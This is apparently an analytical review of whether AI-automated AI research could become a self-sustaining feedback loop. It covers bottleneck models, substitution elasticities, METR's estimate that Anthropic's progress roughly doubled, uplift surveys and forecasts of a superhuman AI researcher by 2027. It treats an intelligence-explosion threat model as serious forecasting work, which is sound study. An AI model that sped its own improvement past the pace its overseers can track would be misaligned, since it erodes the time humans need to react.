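Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computation they used to train each model since 2024. Outsiders could then work out how much progress came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs, and whether algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for figures on how much research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI, and how fast each is growing.

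The value of an ECI point is harder to measure. A company could run the comparison suggested earlier, randomly assigning research teams to either an older model or a newer one that scores four points higher. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, teams with the newer model would have to make about 80 percent more progress for the loop to sustain itself. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, about 35 percent more would be enough. The company would need to measure progress by the improvements that are kept in later models, because teams can write more code without making the next model better.

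A company could also vary each team's computing power at random to learn how much research progress depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that experiments in the next year or two are unlikely to settle whether returns are high enough to sustain acceleration, because AI probably can't yet do all of AI research. Returns in those experiments would diminish even if a later system could sustain acceleration. METR saw this pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements quickly at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. A single trial could therefore underestimate what full automation would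 do. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether agents can keep finding improvements for longer, and whether each ECI point is becoming more valuable.

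## Whether bottlenecks delay the effect until automation is nearly complete

Bottlenecks, like diminishing returns, could hold back AI research. Research consists of many tasks, and when AI speeds up some of them, the others limit the overall pace. The full effect of automation might therefore arrive only when AI takes over the last tasks, which would look like a threshold even if AI had improved gradually.

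### The last human tasks

If a project takes 100 days and AI makes a share f of the work instant, the rest still takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of the work makes research twice as fast, 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast.

Steady automation can therefore lead to an abrupt increase in research speed near the end. Suppose AI already does half the work and takes over another tenth of the original total each year. The speed-up rises from 2 times to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times over four years, and in the fifth year no human work is left to slow the research down. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining work each year, the speed-up doubles every year, with no abrupt change as automation nears completion.

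Real AI also takes time to do its share of the work. If it works 30 times as fast as people, automating 99 percent of the work makes research about 23 times as fast, and automating all of it makes research 30 times as fast. Automating the last percent therefore increases the speed by less than a third, so a sudden jump at the end would require AI that is vastly faster than the people it replaces. The fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder is consistent with this calculation if about a fifth of the work stays as slow as before.

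### When one input can replace another

According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The formula 1/(1 − f) assumes very strong bottlenecks, because it treats research as always needing its tasks in the same proportions. But it also assumes that people can move to the tasks that remain. If programmers can't switch to choosing experiments, for example, automating programming may not speed up research at all.

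Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like gas and electric heating. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that buyers use when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero for left and right shoes, below one for complements and above one for substitutes.

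Research tasks can probably substitute for one another to some extent. If AI automates programming, for example, a team can try fifty rough ideas instead of thinking hard about five. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the standard formula gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − f)², where f is the fraction of tasks automated.

| Share of work automated | Fixed proportions, instant AI | Fixed proportions, AI 30 times as fast as people | Elasticity of 0.5, instant AI |
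|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 23 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one or more, making even one task instant would leave the AI's speed as the only limit on research. The large gains would then come long before full automation.

The loop can also reach a threshold before AI takes over the last task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and assumes that each one percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is one, every doubling of the technology halves the remaining human work. Research then runs twice as fast, provided that AI does its tasks instantly and tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If returns to research are also one,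 loop strength is one while people still do part of the work. If the human share shrinks by half a percent for each one percent improvement, loop strength is 0.5.

The feedback loop stalls if the share of research that needs people stops shrinking. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and 5 percent of the work always needs people, research can never run more than 20 times as fast.

### Chips for experiments

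A laboratory without human researchers still needs computing power to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that the effect of this constraint depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If the two are substitutes, the usual condition on returns decides whether progress keeps accelerating. If they are complements and the supply of chips is fixed, progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

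The elasticity estimate comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, which made it possible to measure how far companies shifted from staff to computing. For each one percent fall in the price of computing relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. An elasticity that high means computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

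But larger models also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without more large experiments, and vice versa.

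The second version makes more sense as a description of research, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The results would not be biased if the true ratio were different but constant. If it varied, the assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Outsiders know little about the true ratio, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10 percent.

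The bottleneck would also ease if AI learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size gave the same information, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability fixed, though improving it is one of the most useful things an AI researcher could do.

In a middle case, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much labour speeds up progress 3.5 times, and a thousand times as much speeds it up 45 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula to question METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the company's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to add chips for experiments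 in proportion, and that allowing for those chips brings AI's share below half. The argument infers the added chips from Anthropic's incentives, so actual figures for its research computing could strengthen or refute it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, but he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can need many chips to discover a method that saves chips in training. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Capability can evidently rise without record-breaking training runs, but this is little evidence of how it would rise if the supply of chips for experiments were also fixed.

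### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A fixed supply of chips could also hold back algorithms if some algorithmic gains appear only in large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain in small models by removing innovations and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects. The total stayed below 100-fold even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested.

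They then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating this trend to the computing power of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

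This is strong evidence that some algorithms help more at larger scale, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), and a small error in the trend would become large when extrapolated to 2023 levels. The study also doesn't cover the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be an old discovery becoming more useful as training runs get larger. In one of the study's examples, developers train the same improved Transformer with ever more computation. Its efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

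Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computation. With 100 units of computation, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling computation after that second improvement quadruples capability, whereas with algorithm quality still at 100 it would only double it. A long stall could thus end in a jump triggered by more chips, with little contribution from the feedback loop at that moment.

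Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this effect weakens the loop, but thinks it does so only slightly. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the supply of chips is fixed, the 2026 algorithms should be tested at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. Measuring every few months would shrink the error further, because training runs grow less between measurements.

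A modest correction can matter near the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is about three-quarters of 3.3-fold, so the correction would lower returns to research from 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson's figures are illustrative and rest on a guess about how companies measure progress, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a partial test of progress under a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, yet the final training run for its DeepSeek-V3 model took only about 2.8 million chip-hours. The test is partial because DeepSeek's chip supply was limited but not fixed, and because the company could use designs that others had discovered with more chips.

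Getting better data may be another bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the designs would show larger gains in larger runs. Even so, an AI that improved only model designs would miss a large source of past progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text gives a one-time boost, but that AI could help create new training exercises.

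### Growth spurts

The growth spurt in the earlier example, where AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes, can end soon. If loop strength starts at 1.5 and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 by the time AI has halved the cost of the process it can improve, because that process then accounts for a third of the total cost instead of half. At that point, overall efficiency has risen by only a third.

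A spurt can end even sooner if there is a limit on how much something can improve. For example, kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips, can at most double in speed if they already run at 50 percent efficiency, and this usually speeds up the whole training process by much less.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, made one important kernel 23 percent faster, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Whitfill and Wu put the saving in total training time at 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, in which case even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

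A spurt of progress may look like the start of a runaway process while it lasts. Whether another follows depends on whether AI has learned to improve the part that is now the bottleneck. If many parts become the bottleneck in turn, the spurts may overlap and overall progress may look smooth.

### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach everything. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

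λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

where h and a are the amounts of human and robot effort, each multiplied by its picking rate. With λ at 0.4, a fast robot soon clears the lower branches and leaves 60 percent of the apples. If people pick a tenth of the remaining apples each year, the robot has saved them just under five years of work. After that, they continue to pick a tenth a year, just as they would have done without it.

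An agent of this kind gives research a head start but no lasting increase in speed, and running it twice doesn't double the head start. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated the head start in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work. Several generations of models have come out since then, and a more capable model brings a new head start.

The evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One new training method, devised by people, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because they joined after people had found many of the easy improvements.

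Agents could still set off a self-sustaining loop if enough discoveries lie just beyond their current ability. Suppose every ten discoveries improve the next generation of agents by one step. If each step puts 12 new discoveries within reach, every generation makes more discoveries than the last, and loop strength is 1.2. If later steps each add only eight, loop strength falls to 0.8 and the loop dies out, even if many harder discoveries remain. A human discovery that opened up a new area of research could restart it.

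Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth anyway, because companies release new models often, human discoveries give agents more to refine, and agents help people with their research.

### When only easily checked abilities accelerate

How hard an improvement is to find depends partly on how hard it is to test. An agent can time a new kernel immediately, but a new model design may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with running models efficiently and getting better results from existing models than with inventing new designs.

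History suggests that this limitation is serious. The switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, on a logarithmic scale, and small experiments understated its value. Agents that rank ideas by quick, small-scale tests could pass over the next such design, and would reject one that did worse than existing designs in those tests, even if it would do better at large scale.

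Progress could accelerate rapidly in programming, games and mathematics but remain much slower in work that has no clear test of success. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon find better model designs. But the acceleration could spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to score well on benchmarks could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

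### Experiments that would decide

Each bottleneck predicts a different pattern, and an AI company could test for most of them.

| Bottleneck | Expected pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI takes over in equal slices | Abrupt near the end, if AI is very fast | Run some projects with people at only one stage and others with none |
| A core of tasks that AI never masters | Gradual speed-up, then a stall | Check whether the projects without people produce usable results |
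| Chips that thinking can't replace | Stall until more chips arrive | Vary the numbers of agents and chips separately |
| Algorithms that need large training runs | Stall, then a jump when chips arrive | Retrain with new algorithms at last year's scale |
| Parts of training that AI can't improve | Growth spurts | Track the cost of each part after every improvement |
| Discoveries beyond an agent's reach | A head start with each new model, often smooth in total | Give every new model the same research problem and budget |
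| Ideas that are hard to check | Abrupt in some fields, gradual in others | Try the designs that agents propose in large training runs |

The test with agents and chips would be the most informative, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. A company could give comparable projects ten times as many AI researchers, ten times as much computing power for experiments, or both. Cunningham and colleagues note that such an experiment would be cheaper with AI labour than with hired people. The table shows how much research effort should rise in each case if the ordinary project has its inputs in balance.

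| Increased tenfold | Fixed proportions | Tadepalli's formula | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers only | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Computing power for experiments only | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The projects would have to include experiments on models nearly as large as the company's best. Small experiments need so little computing that chips might never run short, and the trial would then overstate how well thinking and computing can substitute for each other.

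## What measurements of AI-assisted research show so far

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look outsiders have had at the research loop inside a leading company. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved earlier, and tried to work out how much of the difference was due to AI. It could not vary agents and chips separately, as an experimenter would.

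### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

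Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work.

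Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers accelerate. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate loop strength. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

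### The index behind the figure

The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how the index works, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

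METR included unreleased models and dated them by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. The forum user dprkay uses METR's graph to put the recent trend at about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

| What METR calculated | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 percent interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
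| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not METR's choice of which models to include. The wider range comes largely from assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

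These assumptions matter because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated. On the logistic scale common in item response theory, a rise from 50 to 73 percent correct is the same gain in ability as a rise from 90 to 96 percent. Near the top of a test, a few questions can therefore add several points to the index or none, depending on how difficult the analyst assumes they are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has the same problem with public models.

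METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The AECI may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so that including them distorts the comparison. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the published data, so 1.4 remains a serious possibility.

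### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The main analysis puts the current pace at 1.9 times the old one, so AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and is confident only that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

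A single strong generation of models could also explain the index's faster rise. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, was far ahead of the company's earlier models. If the index kept its earlier pace of 15 points a year and also made a one-time jump of 14 points, it would gain 29 points that year, the same as if its pace had nearly doubled. In the second year, it would gain 15 points if the jump was a one-time event and 29 if the pace had increased.

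Some of that later evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay finds that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well, and suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

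Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to exploit a known method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed that year, around the introduction of reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor and overtook OpenAI's. Hardly anyone credits AI agents with the 2024 change, because agents were still poor. If the leading edge of the field had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up a year later.

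This is the best of the objections, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It explains October 2026 less well. A new training method should yield less as its easiest gains run out, so something else must be keeping the pace high a year later. METR thinks this is now mostly AI. However, OpenAI's trend also stayed roughly straight after its break, apparently without much help from agents. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning that might show which explanation is right, but the public can't check them.

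Hiring probably helped too. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

### How much AI speeds up the people

Uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output, has been measured for longer than the pace of progress has. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers programming tasks to do with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to an update published a year later (METR, 2026). The developers mistakenly believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

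Those tools are now long out of date, and METR thinks developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but it could not measure how much faster. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and many people no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. The METR survey in which technical workers reported an uplift of up to 2x relied on their own estimates, which the early-2025 experiment gives reason to doubt.

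Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the resulting uplift in research output. In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else, because researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

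The answer is nearly the same whether code and other work are poor or good substitutes for each other. The table shows three of Kwa's cases, each with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up at coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and they spend the freed time on other research. With an elasticity of 3, they move nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code. When code output rises eightfold, the two effects almost cancel.

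The weak point is the eightfold figure. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift would be 1.84 to 2.08. People also write things they would never have bothered with otherwise, such as a web page to display the results of one run. If half of the remaining code were worthless, uplift would be only √2.2, or about 1.5. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he says that others at METR disagree with him.

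Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures, with a median of 4x in a March 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about 1.55x instead, and says well-informed employees would probably also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls claimed an average of about 12x with the best internal model, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had objected to another survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

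Research speeds up by less than the uplift because it also needs chips. In the formula Tadepalli uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.77 times as fast. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI had brought it "well short of" a doubling in the pace of progress while its staff felt several times more productive.

### Choosing experiments and running agents

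Coding speed matters less if AI can't choose what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability in *TasteVal*, which has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

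This bears on the idea that AI capability would jump once models acquired research judgement. Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Working backwards, we can estimate that models were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December 2025 and matched them around the middle of 2026. That is very fast, but the improvement took several months, during which models were partly useful, much as Christiano expects.

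Eight tasks is a small sample, and doing well on them falls short of running a research programme. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Most of the benefit at Anthropic still seems to come from people using AI in their work.

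OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers use. The share of research computing power that runs coding models rose 100-fold, which is a doubling every four weeks. Another such rise is impossible if the share is now above one percent. Spending per researcher may also be near a limit. From a graph by OpenAI, dprkay estimates that a heavy user at the company (90th percentile) doubled daily spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, four more doublings would bring it to $12,000 a day. The figures show that OpenAI thinks agents are worth a great deal of computing power, but they don't measure how much research it gets in return.

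### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the previous rate of progress, whether observed or expected. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

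That disagreement was over a few hundredths, although nobody can measure the quantity to within a few tenths. It mattered because the policy sets a threshold at two, and METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed it.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The change is informative because Anthropic can see the evidence it redacted, but it is not a new measurement, since companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors early.

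The doubling METR found doesn't necessarily satisfy the policy either, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR compared the past year with an average over the previous nineteen months, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, a pace of 29 is only 1.6 times as fast.

The line at two is an administrative choice and has no special meaning in the theory of the loop. A company can cross it while loop strength is below one, or stay short of it for years after loop strength has passed one, as in Burtsev's middle scenario. The line is useful because faster progress leaves safety researchers and governments less time to react, even if loop strength stays below one.

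### If acceleration compounds

Cotra infers much more from the doubling, estimating that it requires roughly ten times as much research labour. Suppose better algorithms used to supply 60 of every 100 units of progress, and larger training runs the other 40. If progress doubles to 200 units and training runs still supply 40, algorithms must supply 160, which is 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra puts this factor at about two to three. Discovering algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two count equally, labour must be multiplied by the square of that factor, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour required is higher still.

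She finds it striking that staff polls gave about twelve, but an emoji poll could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and her own figure is sensitive to its assumptions. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, the range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4, and any extra chips for experiments would lower it further. Coding alone also probably can't explain an uplift of ten, since under Kwa's formula that would take 100 times as much code. Either AI now helps a great deal with the rest of research, or the true speed-up is smaller than two.

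Her headline forecast is conditional: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Simple arithmetic shows how much the forecast depends on this condition. Over the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. Suppose it now needs another ten years' worth of progress at the old rate to reach some goal.

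| What happens to the pace | Time to make ten old years of progress |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| Rises by half after the next two old years, then by a quarter, an eighth and so on | 3.1 years |
| Doubles after every two old years | 1.9 years |

The acceleration compounds only in the last row. These numbers are not Cotra's. A faster doubling or a nearer goal would bring the date forward but would not change the order of the rows.

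Some evidence suggests that the pace will keep rising. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had expected slower progress, take METR's figures to imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

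| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Only the full model assumes that automation speeds up progress further. The other three dates come from recent trends, so someone can expect near-full automation by 2028 without believing that acceleration compounds. Compounding matters more for what happens after that point. The four dates are not fully independent, since most draw on data from one company and two rely on that company's descriptions of its own work.

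The case against Cotra's condition is that nobody has yet seen it hold. METR's main analysis has one change of slope, with a straight line on either side. OpenAI's earlier doubling did not lead to another. Some of the current gains also come from increases that can't continue for long. One is the growing share of training computation that goes to reinforcement learning, which dprkay thinks may already be too high to double again. A result that was very unlikely under a forecasting model may mean that the measurement is too high or that the model was wrong. If the overall pace is really 1.3 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

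### Loop strength and a doubled pace

Suppose that new staff and chips alone would raise the index by 15 points a year. A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually double this to 30 points a year. The pace would stay there as long as staff and chips kept growing as before, and would fall if they stopped. In this simple model, a pace that settles at m times its old value means a loop strength of 1 − 1/m. METR's figures of 1.4, 1.9 and 2.9 would therefore give loop strengths of 0.29, 0.47 and 0.66. Even a very large settled speed-up would mean a loop strength below one, because the pace never settles when the loop strength is above one.

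But Anthropic's pace may still be changing. The next table shows the pace as a multiple of the pace before AI helped, for each successive round after AI begins to help.

| Rounds of feedback | Loop strength 0.5 | Loop strength 0.9 | Loop strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

A measured pace of 1.9 could come from a weak loop after three rounds or a much stronger one after a single round, and METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. So the doubling is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and fairly good evidence that AI is now a large part of the reason, but it doesn't show that the loop would sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a self-sustaining loop would require each index point to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

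The doubling also doesn't show that the change was sudden. Fitting two straight lines produces a kink even if the change was gradual. If the index had risen at a rate that climbed steadily from about 6 points a year in March 2024 to about 34 in October 2026, it would also have averaged 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after. Epoch AI allows for this in its work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated by comparing lines that break with curves that steepen continuously. The two are very hard to tell apart with a few noisy scores from one company.

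## How a forecaster could tell a threshold from gradual change

More scores would help only if the forecaster decides how to interpret them before seeing them. Someone who has already seen the graph can usually choose a scale, a starting date and a set of models that make a bend look sharp, or choose different ones that make it look smooth.

### Fixing the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale on which to plot AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and measuring acceleration requires knowing how much. This is a strong objection to any claim that AI in general is accelerating, but a weaker one to claims about narrower quantities with a natural unit, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed score.

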